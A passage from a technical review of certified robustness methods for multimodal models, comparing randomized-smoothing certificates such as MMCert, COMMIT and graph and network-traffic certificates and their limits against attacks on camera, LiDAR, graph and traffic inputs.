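| r_2 = 2r_1 | 0.0324 | 0.0238 | 11 | 15 |
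| r_2 = 3r_1 | 0.0432 | 0.0260 | 8 | 14 |
| r_2 = 4r_1 | 0.0540 | 0.0281 | 6 | 13 |

If an attacker can change ten colour pixels and ten depth pixels, the overlap is 0.806 for the merged method and 0.805 for MMCert. If the attacker can change ten colour pixels and 40 depth pixels, the overlap falls to 0.583 for the merged method and 0.755 for MMCert. The merged method would then need a vote share of 0.917, which is higher than 100 votes can establish.

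Using 1,000 votes instead of 100 would help both methods. The limit for equal budgets would rise from 17 to 30 pixels, and the limits in the last row would rise to 12 for the merged method and 23 for MMCert. Another option is to accept a few false certificates. Fischer and colleagues describe a correction that limits the chance of k or more errors instead of the chance of any. With 100 votes, tolerating up to 99 false certificates per image would raise MMCert's limit for equal budgets from 17 to 20 pixels, which is still less than 0.005% of the image.

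### The gap at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues report that MMCert scored higher than the merged method at every budget they tested, including equal ones. Overlap cannot explain the gap at equal budgets, because MMCert's overlap is very slightly worse there. The base model's predictions must therefore have been more consistent across MMCert's copies.

A merged copy has about 5,000 colour pixels, give or take 50, so the mix of colour and depth hardly varies. Variation in the mix therefore can't explain the result here, although large variation in the number of image frames was one likely cause in the emotion test.

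MMCert's copies contain 9,000 colour pixels, compared with 5,000 in the merged method's, which could help. However, Wang and colleagues tested three splits of the 10,000 pixels, with k_1 equal to k_2, three times k_2 and nine times k_2, and all three performed similarly at equal budgets. The equal split draws almost exactly the same kind of copy as the merged method, so if it does as well as the 9,000/1,000 split, sampling at test time cannot account for much of the gap.

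Training is the remaining possible explanation. For MMCert, Wang and colleagues independently chose the share of pixels each of the two images would keep in each training copy. For the merged method, they drew pixels from the joined list, so both images always kept nearly the same share. MMCert's more varied training may have produced a better model. Chance differences between training runs could also matter, with only 231 training images and 58 test images.

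### How far the split can go

When the attacker had the larger budget for depth, splits with more colour pixels did better, and their lead grew with r_2/r_1. (One sentence in the paper swaps k_1 and k_2, but the plot legends in the published version make the direction clear.) Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer elements from the modality that the attacker can change more, as long as this does not reduce accuracy without an attack.

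That condition matters because overlap alone would favour discarding the depth image. With 10,000 colour pixels and no depth pixels, each changed colour pixel reduces the overlap by 0.0217, and changes to depth don't reduce it at all. At r_2 = 4r_1, this is a smaller loss than the 0.0281 of the 9,000/1,000 split.

Discarding depth would be a poor choice when the images are complete. On R2D, a set of simulated road scenes, Fan and colleagues' network reached an IoU of 86.6% from colour alone, 94.5% from surface normals alone and 96.7% from both.

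Random deletion makes surface normals hard to compute, because each normal depends on neighbouring depth values. The simplest version of Fan and colleagues' method compares the pixels to the left and right, and those above and below. If a copy keeps 1,000 random depth pixels, only about two places in the image still have both their left and right neighbours, and only about one copy in 100,000 has a place with all four. The defender cannot avoid this by computing the normals before deleting pixels, because one changed depth pixel would then alter several normals and the certificate would no longer hold.

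The retrained model may have learned some other way to use isolated depth values. More probably, it relied mainly on colour, so changes to depth had little effect. An uneven split can also fail completely when the answer depends on both inputs. In the meme test, Delattre and colleagues also tried keeping the whole image with 20% of the text, and the whole text with 20% of the image. They could not certify any of about 100 examples with either split.

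### Guessing which input the attacker prefers

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who could change more colour pixels than depth pixels. For these attacks they set MMCert to k_1 = 4,000 and k_2 = 6,000 and left the merged method at 10,000. MMCert again did better at every ratio, but the new split reduces overlap only slightly. At r_1 = 4r_2, the overlap per unit of r_2 is 0.047, compared with 0.054 for the merged method. Reversing the first split, to 1,000 colour pixels and 9,000 depth pixels, would have reduced it to 0.028, but the model might not have recognised the road from so few colour pixels.

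One could object that changing MMCert's split for each attacker assumes the defender knows in advance which input the attacker will favour. The table below gives the results when the defender must use one split for every attacker. Each figure is the calculated limit for the smaller of the two budgets, with 100 votes.

| Colour / depth pixels kept | Equal budgets | Depth budget four times larger | Colour budget four times larger |
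|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, 10,000 in total | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| 7,500 / 2,500 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| 4,000 / 6,000 | 17 | 6 | 7 |

A certificate based on a wrong guess is still true, because it states both budgets, but its certified region is too small in the direction the attacker chooses. The 9,000/1,000 split can cover up to 174 changed depth pixels if the colours are untouched, but only 19 changed colour pixels if the depth is untouched. The merged method covers any combination of 34 changed pixels. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the split, and such an attacker would change 20 colour pixels, one more than the split can cover.

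The MMCert paper argues that randomized ablation is essentially a special case of its own method, so some choice of k_1 and k_2 must do at least as well. This is roughly true of the overlap for any known pair of budgets. But no split with the same total gives more overlap than randomized ablation against both kinds of attacker. A defender who has no idea which kind to expect should keep the same fraction of each image, as randomized ablation already does.

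Defenders often have some idea which sensor is easier to attack. A system may authenticate one sensor's data, or an attacker may need costlier equipment to tamper with it. Wang and colleagues' default attacker has a larger budget for depth than for colour, but the evidence for cars points the other way. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, which Wang and colleagues cite, Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked only the camera input of models that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and they describe the camera as the more affordable target. The reversed test, which gives the attacker the larger budget for colour, is closer to that threat, and there the separate fractions reduce the cost by only 7% to 12%.

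## Camera and LiDAR: one physical change that moves both inputs

In the road test, the attacker could change the colour and depth pixels separately. A physical change to a scene gives an attacker less freedom. If the car ahead turns by ten degrees, a camera and a laser scanner both record the turn, and each angle produces one particular pair of image and scan. Huang and colleagues designed COMMIT (AAAI 2025) to certify models against such changes.

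The laser scanner, or LiDAR, sends out pulses of light and measures how far they travel before they hit something. Its output is a point cloud, a list of 3D positions. The fusion models in this test take an image and a point cloud, draw a 3D box around each object they detect, and give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### A curve instead of a product set

In COMMIT, the attacker chooses a single number z, which is either the angle of the car ahead (up to 30° in either direction) or its distance (10 to 15 metres). This number determines both the image and the point cloud, so the possible attacks form a curve in the space of input pairs. Counting only whole degrees, the rotation curve has 61 pairs. A product set would allow any of the 61 images with any of the 61 point clouds, giving 3,721 pairs, and allowing bounded changes to individual pixels and points would give far more.

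A pixel budget would not work here. The test images are only 64 by 87 pixels. Suppose the car covers 1,000 of those pixels and turning it changes their 3,000 colour values by about 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The l2 size of the change is then about 11. If the car differs from the road behind it by a similar amount, a budget of 11 would also let the attacker replace the car with road. No camera-only method could certify that a detector still finds the car, because the altered image may no longer show one. Restricting the attacker to the curve excludes images in which the car has been erased.

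### Three reasons why ordinary smoothing does not transfer

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary randomized smoothing cannot certify these models against a turning or moving car:

- It adds the same noise to every input value, although a camera and a LiDAR need different amounts.
- Turning a car changes the input by far more than a norm budget can cover. Other smoothing methods handle such changes by randomizing the transformation itself, but they need a formula for the transformed input. No simple formula can show the hidden side of a car.
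- Existing certificates cover class labels and single numbers. Researchers judge a 3D box by its IoU, here the volume it shares with the true box divided by the volume the two cover together.

Only the first reason concerns having two inputs, and rescaling each input by its own noise level already solves that problem. The other two also apply to a camera-only detector.

### Covering the curve with a grid

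COMMIT divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1° and uses a simulator to produce the image and point cloud at each step. Smoothing then only has to cover the short gaps between steps.

Since a detector outputs numbers, COMMIT replaces the vote with a median. The defender adds noise to 1,000 copies of the image and point cloud, runs the detector on each copy and uses the middle confidence score as the prediction. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on robust object detectors, points out that median smoothing works directly on a detector's structured output, without reducing detection to classification.

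Two distances determine how far the median can move between grid points. M_x is the largest l2 distance between the image at any allowed angle and the image at the nearest grid angle. M_p is the same distance for point clouds. With noise levels σ_x and σ_p, the defender computes

q = Φ( −√( M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p² ) )

The square root is the joint length from the earlier Gaussian case, with the attacker's budgets replaced by the gaps in the grid. The median score at every angle in the range is at least the lowest q-quantile across the grid angles.

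Suppose M_x = 0.1, M_p = 0.05 and both noise levels are 0.25. The square root is then 0.45 and q is 0.33. If the score a third of the way up the sorted list is at least 0.8 at every grid angle, the model is certified to detect the car with confidence of at least 0.8 throughout the range. In practice, the defender reads a slightly lower position in the list to allow for sampling error. A LiDAR-only model would need to pass only at q = 0.42, because the M_x term disappears. Adding the second sensor therefore makes the test somewhat stricter, and a fusion model needs steadier outputs to pass.

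The number of samples again limits how much the inputs may change between grid points. COMMIT divides its 5% error probability among the 600 grid steps. With 1,000 samples per step, even the lowest score in the list is a valid bound only if the square root is below about 2.35. For σ = 0.25, the image and point cloud together may therefore change by at most 0.59 between grid points. Certifying the 11-unit change in one step would require a σ of about 4.7, nearly five times the range from black to white.

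Certifying one scene takes 600,000 runs of the detector, which is feasible before deployment. Allowing the car to turn and move at once, with the 500 distance steps that Huang and colleagues use, would take 300 million runs. The method therefore requires an attack with very few parameters. It also requires producing the image and point cloud at every grid point, so a car on the road cannot compute a certificate for the scene in front of it.

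### The assumption behind the guarantee

A defender cannot measure M_x and M_p exactly, because there are infinitely many angles between two grid points. COMMIT measures the distance between the inputs at neighbouring grid points and assumes that no two angles in that interval produce inputs further apart. If a reflection appeared on the windscreen partway through the interval but was absent at both ends, the assumption would fail and the certificate could be wrong.

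Huang and colleagues say the assumption is hard to prove and support it with measurements. They picked random pairs of angles within intervals of 0.06° and compared the distance between each pair's images with the distance between the images at the interval's endpoints. The endpoint images were always farther apart. But the rotation certificates use steps of 0.1°, wider than the intervals in this check, and the plots cover only images, not LiDAR data.

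Point clouds are more worrying. A laser pulse that just catches the edge of a car may miss it after a tiny turn and hit a wall ten metres behind. If the point cloud is in metres, this point alone makes M_p at least ten, far above the limit of 0.59. If the pulse hits the car again before the end of the step, measuring only the endpoints would miss the jump.

### From seven numbers to a certified box

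Seven numbers define a 3D box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its angle. COMMIT smooths each number separately and gives it certified lower and upper limits. It then computes a lower bound on the IoU of any box within these limits by dividing a lower bound on the shared volume by an upper bound on the combined volume.

This is safe but looser than necessary, because the two bounds can come from different boxes. Suppose the true car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the certified limits are 3.8 to 4.2 metres for length and 1.9 to 2.1 metres for width. The centre may be off by up to 0.3 metres along the car's length, and the height and angle are exact. The worst box within these limits has an IoU of 0.82. COMMIT's formula takes the shared area from the smallest box and the combined area from the largest. It also subtracts the errors for both a forward and a backward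 shift, although a box can shift only one way. The resulting bound is 0.64.

*VerifIoU* (2024) bounds the IoU without smoothing, by propagating intervals through a single-input detector that finds runways in images. It reports that bounding the IoU function more tightly improved the results. According to *LipSSD*, formal verification of this kind does not yet work for large detection models.

### Results for a turning car

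Huang and colleagues tested COMMIT on 62 scenes with a car ahead in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared a camera-only detector (MonoCon), a LiDAR-only detector (SECOND) and two fusion models (CLOCs and FocalsConv). All four scored perfectly on the unaltered simulated data. The scenes come from only 15 places in one simulated town, and 40 of them come from four of those places, with different car colours and surroundings.

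The table gives two certified rates. The detection rate is the share of scenes in which the confidence stays at 0.8 or above for every angle in the range. AP@50 is the share in which the IoU stays above 0.5.

| Model | Sensors | Detection, up to 20° | Detection, up to 30° | AP@50, up to 20° | AP@50, up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 75.81% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
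| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 50.00% | 69.35% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No model does well on both measures. FocalsConv always reports a car but has no certified box. The detection rate alone is a weak guarantee because it uses the most confident "car" box, wherever that box is. A detector that reported a car in every scene would score 100%. At 30°, CLOCs has one kind of certificate for 31 of the 62 scenes and the other kind for 33, so anywhere from two to 31 scenes could have both.

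SECOND's detection rate of 0% depends on the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, its certified rate up to 20° is 100%, while CLOCs reaches 67.74%. The models' scores are not on a common scale, so a fixed threshold of 0.8 favours models that tend to give high scores.

### How much of the loss comes from the proof

Because only the angle varies, a search can come close to finding the true worst case. Huang and colleagues tried 6,000 angles between −30° and 30°, in steps of 0.01°. The difference between the share of scenes where this search found no failure and the share with a certificate is therefore a good estimate of how much robustness the proof misses. The next table compares the two shares for AP@50 at angles up to 30°. It includes MVX-Net, a third fusion model that appears in the AAAI version of the paper.

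| Model | Survived the search | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 3.23% | 0% |
| SECOND | 54.84% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 98.39% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | 100% | 0% |

The 0% results have different causes. FocalsConv misplaced the box at some angle in every scene, so no certificate was possible. MVX-Net kept an IoU above 0.5 at every angle tried, so its 0% almost certainly comes from a limitation of the proof method.

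The IoU bound is the most likely cause of the gap between the certified rates and the rates under attack. Certified detection rates, which involve a single number, are mostly equal or close to the rates under attack. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, however, every certified rate is 0%, even at 10°, where the search found no failure for SECOND in any of the 62 scenes. This is to be expected, because the formula can turn a true worst case of 0.82 into 0.64. The grid seems to matter less, since using 600 steps instead of 200 for a range of ±10° changed none of the certified rates on 15 scenes.

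The AAAI table lists a certified detection rate of 99.71% for MVX-Net at 30°, which must be an error. A certified rate is a lower bound on the rate under attack, but the table lists only 93.55% under attack. In addition, no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%.

### Does a second sensor help?

Huang and colleagues conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor models. At 30°, the AP@50 results support this for CLOCs but not for FocalsConv or MVX-Net. At 20°, LiDAR alone does better than any fusion model. CLOCs adds a camera-based detector to SECOND, the LiDAR-only model. Adding the camera lowered the certified AP@50 from 100% to 69.35% at 20°, but raised it from 0% to 67.74% at 25°.

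These results also depend on the noise. The figures above use σ = 0.25. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues repeat the rotation test with σ = 0.5, and the ranking at 20° reverses: CLOCs rises to 91.93% and SECOND drops to 0%. With the better noise level for each model, SECOND leads by 100% to 92% at 20°, and CLOCs leads by 92% to 0% at 25°. (At 30°, the certified figures listed for CLOCs are the same for both noise levels. The row for σ = 0.5 is probably a copying error, since its rate at an IoU threshold of 0.3 is higher than the rate for the narrower range of 25°.)

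SECOND's 100% is somewhat doubtful, because another appendix table, which covers 15 of the 62 scenes, lists its certified AP@50 as 0% at 10°, 20° and 30°. The two results cannot both be right unless the tests used different noise levels.

For a car between 10 and 15 metres away, fusion has a clearer advantage. CLOCs is the only model with any certified AP@50 over the full range, at 48.39%. Its certified detection rate is 61.29%, compared with 27.42% for MonoCon and 0% for SECOND and FocalsConv. FocalsConv mostly does fail under attack, keeping an accurate box in only 8.06% of scenes. Huang and colleagues suggest that it relies heavily on image features, and that moving the car disturbs both inputs at once. MVX-Net has the highest certified detection rate, 85.48%, but again no certified boxes.

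In the illustrated failures, the camera-based model missed a car whose colour resembled that of background objects, and the LiDAR-based model missed cars close to benches or grass. Each sensor can compensate for the other's failures, but whether fusion helps depends on how a model combines the two. CLOCs merges the candidate boxes from two complete detectors, so an object that one detector misses may still be among the candidates.

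None of these experiments tests the benefit of separate noise levels, because σ_x and σ_p were equal in each one (0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance). Ordinary smoothing would add the same noise to one merged list. The certificates' success therefore comes from the grid, the median and the box bound. Testing the same models with different ratios of σ_x to σ_p would show whether the first of the three obstacles matters much in practice.

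### Attacks that leave the curve

COMMIT gives no useful guarantee if an attacker alters the two sensors independently. Its certificates do cover a thin tube around the curve, because smoothing protects a small ball around each grid point. But with σ = 0.25 the ball's radius is at most 0.59, which for the image alone is about one brightness step out of 255 in every colour value. Wang and colleagues' MMCert does cover independent changes to both modalities, but only to a small number of elements in each.

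An attacker can make the camera and LiDAR inputs disagree without faking any sensor data. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that change only the timing. A fusion system pairs each camera frame with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest, so an attacker who forges timestamps can make it combine a current image with an old scan. If a car is approaching at 10 metres per second and the LiDAR scans ten times per second, a delay of one scan puts the car a metre further away in the point cloud than in the image, for example at 13 metres instead of 12. A COMMIT certificate for 10 to 15 metres does not cover this pair, because it covers only pairs in which both inputs show the car at the same distance.

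Shahriar and colleagues tested two detectors, including MVX-Net, and report that delaying the LiDAR by a single frame lowered average precision for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. For a model that tracks objects over time, camera delays did more harm than LiDAR delays, and a delay of three camera frames cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73%.

Attacking only one sensor also moves the inputs off the curve. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar models, changing one input at a time. Their camera attacks included motion blur, which earlier researchers had caused by using sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. Moderate camera attacks severely degraded the results, while radar attacks did less harm. The models depended mainly on the camera, so an intact radar signal did little to protect them.

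*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that most examined a single sensor. It also simulated a coordinated attack that uses an infrared laser against the camera and false signals against the LiDAR to make a nonexistent object appear. COMMIT's guarantee is about not missing a real car, so it would not rule out such false objects even if they lay on the curve.

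Some physical attacks change all the sensors' inputs consistently but have too many parameters for a grid. Khan and colleagues describe objects designed to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. If 100 movable corners define an object's shape, the attacker controls 300 coordinates, and a grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

The timing attack is easier to certify against because it adds only one parameter. A defender could extend the grid to cover both the car's distance and the mismatch between the sensors. With one-centimetre steps and a mismatch of up to a metre either way, the grid would need about 100,000 points and 100 million runs of the detector per scene. Huang and colleagues did not test such a grid. The models might not pass, since Shahriar and colleagues' results suggest that some detectors fail at mismatches of this size.

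## Graphs and network traffic: several kinds of feature in one input

A citation network contains both links and words, and a record of internet traffic contains packet sizes, delays and yes/no flags, though few people would call either multi-modal because each arrives as a single input. An attacker may be able to change all of these features, and a model tolerates a different amount of noise in each. Adding the same noise to all of them therefore causes the same problem as adding it to a merged list of pixels and sound readings. In one set of traffic experiments, base models that could not handle noise at all caused an even larger loss, which a better proof cannot fix.

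### Why one flip probability fails on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Cora-ML, a common test graph, has 2,810 scientific papers as nodes and 7,981 citation links as edges. Each paper has 2,879 yes/no attributes that record which words appear in its abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each paper using its own words and those of the papers linked to it.

This information fits into one list of zeros and ones, with an entry for every pair of papers and for every combination of paper and word. The simplest way to smooth such a list is to flip each entry with the same probability p. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) points out that such flipping destroys the graph, because nearly all entries are zeros. With p = 0.01, each paper gains about 28 false links, while the average paper has only six real ones.

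This is still too little noise for a useful certificate. If the attacker flips a single entry, the attacked value appears in 1% of the clean copies but 99% of the attacked ones. By the Neyman–Pearson calculation, the prediction is safe only if the clean vote share is above 99.5%.

### Separate probabilities for additions and deletions

Bojchevski and colleagues instead delete each existing edge or word with probability p₋ and add each missing one with probability p₊. A paper in Cora-ML has about 51 words on average. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, a noisy copy keeps about 20 of them and gains about 28 false ones. With a single flip probability of 0.1, it would keep about 46 but gain about 283 false ones.

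The attacker also has two budgets, r_a for additions and r_d for deletions. To find the worst-case bound, the defender needs the likelihood ratio of every possible noisy copy. Entries that the attacker leaves alone have the same distribution before and after the attack, so they cancel out. Among the r_a + r_d entries that the attacker changes, all that matters is how many differ from the clean input in the noisy copy. If that number is q, the ratio of attacked to clean probability is

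((1 − p₋)/p₊)^(q − r_d) × ((1 − p₊)/p₋)^(q − r_a)

The copies therefore fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, called regions, each with a constant ratio. Suppose the attacker adds one word and deletes another, with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01. The three regions have clean probabilities of 0.396, 0.598 and 0.006, and attacked probabilities of 0.006, 0.598 and 0.396. If the clean vote share is 0.95, the worst model gives the winning label to all of the first region and to 0.554 of the second region's 0.598. The label's share under attack is then 0.560, still a majority, so the prediction is safe.

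The number of regions does not depend on the size of the graph. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues could need up to (d + 1)² regions for an input with d entries, which is impractical for a graph with millions of possible edges. On ImageNet photographs, the two methods gave the same certified accuracy, but the newer one took 2.5 milliseconds to compute the certificate from the vote share, while the earlier one took four days.

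Separate probabilities also allow larger budgets. The table below gives the largest number of word changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify on Cora-ML, averaged over the papers in that dataset.

| Smoothing method | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|
| One flip probability, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Randomized ablation, keeping 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
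| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The first two rows use the strongest noise that keeps accuracy reasonable. The gain therefore comes from adding noise where the model tolerates it, as with separate noise levels for colour and depth.

### Certifying edges and words together

Edges usually tolerate less noise than words, so Bojchevski and colleagues give each its own pair of probabilities and its own two budgets, instead of smoothing the joined list of edges and words with one pair of probabilities. The noise in the edges is independent of the noise in the words, so each joint region combines one edge region with one word region, and its probabilities and likelihood ratio are the products of those for the two regions.

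For example, suppose the attacker deletes one edge and adds one word. The defender deletes edges with probability 0.4 and adds them with probability 0.001, and deletes words with probability 0.6 and adds them with probability 0.01. Two edge regions and two word regions give four joint regions.

| Noisy copy contains | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge but not the word | 0.594 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
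| Both | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.396 | 0.5994 | 1.5 |
| The word but not the edge | 0.004 | 0.3996 | 100 |

With a clean vote share of 0.95, the worst model fills the first two rows and most of the third. Its share under attack is then 0.53, so the prediction is safe.

Chaining is unreliable here because the bound depends on the order in which the changes are handled. Bounding the effect of the deleted edge first and the added word second also gives 0.53, but the opposite order gives 0.001. Both bounds are valid, but only the first is useful. The joint calculation does not depend on order and is never worse than either chain.

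The price is more computation. If A stands for the edges and F for the words, the number of joint regions is

(r_a^A + r_d^A + 1) × (r_a^F + r_d^F + 1)

Bojchevski and colleagues note that the four budgets are typically below 100, so there are fewer than 40,000 regions, which is easy to handle. But each extra kind of feature multiplies the count. With budgets of 99, three kinds of feature give about 7.9 million regions and four give about 1.6 billion. Gaussian noise avoids this growth because each extra input only adds a term to the sum of squares.

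Bojchevski and colleagues report slightly worse certificates in their joint test on Cora-ML than when the attacker could change only the edges or only the words. Additions were especially hard to certify, partly because of the noise settings. They added false edges with probability 0.00002 and deleted real ones with probability 0.4, so an edge added by the attacker would survive in 60% of the noisy copies. The other 40% are too few to form a majority, so certification requires an almost unanimous clean vote. By the two-class rule, no more than about seven of their million noisy copies could have the wrong label.

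More deletion noise would make an added edge easier to certify, but would also remove more of the real graph. Part of the weakness also reflects a real vulnerability in the model, since most papers have few links and an attacker can often change a paper's predicted class by linking it to a few papers from another class.

### Voting over fixed parts of a graph

Bojchevski and colleagues' certificate covers changes to edges and attributes but assumes a fixed set of nodes. *AGNNCert* (2025) also covers changes to the nodes themselves, in any combination with changes to edges and node features. Its guarantee is deterministic and applies to both node and graph classification.

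A defender can get a deterministic guarantee by dividing a graph's edges into groups, as Hammoudeh and Lowd divide an input's features. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes this approach, in which a GNN labels the subgraph that each group forms. Each label counts as one vote, so each changed edge affects only one vote. If the winner has 40 votes and the runner-up 20, an attacker must change at least ten votes to force a tie.

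This method lets a defender cover several kinds of change without multiplying regions. The defender only has to count how many subgraphs each change can affect and add up the counts. But the proof has to assume that every affected subgraph votes for the runner-up, and each subgraph contains only part of the graph.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to attackers who alter the graph before training. It reports certificates for perturbation sizes of up to 25 in its node classification tests and 30 in its graph classification tests. Using more subgraphs raised the certified size but lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Dividing the graph by node rather than by edge gave better protection against attackers who manipulated nodes or their features, because dividing by edge can spread a single node's edges across many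 groups.

### Padding, delays and dummy packets

Network operators use machine learning to recognise malicious traffic from patterns such as packet size and timing, even when the content is encrypted. An attacker can disguise a flow (one exchange of packets) by making continuous changes, such as lengthening packets with padding or delaying them, or discrete ones, such as inserting dummy packets.

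Suppose the first four packets of a flow have lengths of 60, 1,500, 60 and 1,500 bytes. If an attacker pads both short packets by 100 bytes, the l2 change is 141. If the attacker instead inserts a 60-byte dummy packet at the start, the first four lengths become 60, 60, 1,500 and 60, an l2 change of about 2,500. Gaussian noise with σ = 500 bytes and a vote share of 0.99 certifies a radius of 1,163, which covers the padding but not the dummy packet. A certificate based on deleting packets can cover a few dummy packets, but not one byte of padding on every packet, because that counts as changing the whole flow.

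*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first certificate for traffic models against attacks that combine additive changes with inserted packets. The method creates noisy copies of a flow by randomizing it to match both kinds of change, then derives the certified region from the combined noise. It works with models that take summary statistics, sequences of packets or raw bytes.

Yan and colleagues compared CertTA with three earlier methods: ordinary randomized smoothing; RS-Del, which deletes elements at random; and *BARS* (2023), which shapes continuous noise to suit the features. The tests covered six traffic models, two datasets and three attacks that mix both kinds of change. They report significantly stronger guarantees than the earlier methods, with very little loss of accuracy on clean traffic.

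We would expect CertTA to have some advantage, because the attacks included changes that the earlier methods were not designed to cover. The comparison therefore supports using noise that matches the attack, but does not show that CertTA's certificate is the best possible for its noise. Delattre and colleagues call CertTA an "ad hoc certification method" built from composed noise distributions. They object that it lacks a general theory, but do not dispute that its certificates are valid. They prove an exact worst-case bound for Gaussian noise combined with discrete noise.

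Yan and colleagues also combined their certified models with anomaly detectors, which flag traffic that looks unusual. An attacker's small changes may fall within the certified range, while large ones may set off the detector. They report that this combination consistently defended well against both weak and strong attacks. That result is empirical, because the certificate does not guarantee that the detector will catch every large change.

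### Adding noise only where the attacker can act

Some systems summarise each flow as a table of features and give the table to a language model as text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies such models by adding Gaussian noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as ports, flags and the sizes of outgoing packets. These make up 14 of 25 features in one dataset, 25 of 82 in another and 27 of 83 in a third.

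The proof is Cohen and colleagues' proof restricted to the controllable features. It is valid as long as the other features stay fixed, just as an image certificate is valid when the attacker cannot change the text. This is a strong assumption for traffic, because Li's controllable features exclude those that an attacker controls only indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions. An attacker who delays outgoing packets will usually change that average too, and the certificate does not cover the resulting flow.

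The certificate also treats yes/no flags as continuous numbers. Flipping one flag is a change of size 1, but with the main settings of σ = 0.25 and 200 votes, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.456. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because no attacker within that radius can flip one, but this also means the certificate offers no protection against an attacker who does.

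Categories cause a similar problem. One dataset numbers its three network protocols and 66 services, then rescales both sets of numbers to run from 0 to 1. Switching to the next protocol on the list therefore changes the value by 0.5, while switching to the next service changes it by only 0.015. The certificate can cover the change of service but not the change of protocol, although the numbering may have nothing to do with how much either change affects the model.

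### A loose proof or an unstable model

Li trained and tested several versions of two language models, LLaMA3 and Qwen3, each with eight billion parameters. Li trained some versions only on clean flows and others on each clean flow plus two or four noisy copies. Li also trained and certified versions with noise in every feature. The table gives certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.05 with σ = 0.25. For the results in the clean-training column, Li added noise only to the controllable features during certification.

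| Dataset and model | Clean training | Controllable features, 2 copies | All features, 2 copies | Controllable features, 4 copies | All features, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 20.6% | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14.4% | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33.3% | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 56.7% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
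| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | – | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | – | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

After clean training, three of the four results were no better than guessing among the dataset's three or four classes. Training with noise raised them by 43 to 55 percentage points with the same proof, noise level and certified features. The low scores therefore came from the models rather than a loose certificate.

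The same pattern is clearer on RT-IoT2022. After training with two noisy copies, LLaMA3 had a vote share of at most one half on 78% of the test flows. No smoothing certificate based on a majority vote can cover such a flow, however tight the bound. After training with four copies, 76% of the flows had a vote share above 0.8, and certified accuracy rose from 4% to 76%. But the same change lowered LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%, so more noisy copies are not always better.

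Most of Li's largest reported gain came from a mismatch between the noise used in training and in testing. On CIC-IDS-2018, Li certified 76% of flows with LLaMA3 when adding noise to the controllable features only, compared with 4% when adding it to all features. Both figures came from a model trained with noise in the controllable features only, so the second test added noise that was absent from training. A model trained with noise in all features reached 57%. The mismatch therefore accounts for 53 points of the 72-point gap, and the choice of features accounts for the other 19.

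Even this smaller gap does not come from a tighter formula. An attack on the controllable features has the same length whether or not the other features receive noise, so the same vote share gives the same radius. Leaving the other features without noise can only help by making the votes more consistent. On HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 did better with noise in every feature, probably because training with that noise made it more stable.

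Li also took the models trained with noise in all features and certified them with noise in random sets of features, each as large as the controllable set. Certified accuracy averaged 72% for the random sets and was 70% for the controllable set. But a certificate for a random set leaves out many of the features that the attacker can change. Certified accuracy can therefore show which method protects better only if both certificates cover the same attacks.

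At this small radius, using 1,000 votes instead of 200 raised certified accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average, so a shortage of votes was not the main obstacle.

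## Image and text together: why separate certificates do not add up

A model that evaluates an image and its text together needs Gaussian noise for the image and noise that replaces or hides whole tokens for the text. In an ICML 2026 paper, Delattre and colleagues derived the worst-case bound for a model that receives both kinds of noise at once.

Their bound is exact, meaning that no method can guarantee a higher vote share from the clean vote share and the noise alone. Simpler methods can therefore be judged against it. Chaining separate bounds for the picture and the text, as with two Gaussian inputs, gives a valid but weaker certificate. Adding the two losses instead can overstate the guaranteed vote share.

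### Likelihood ratios for pictures and words

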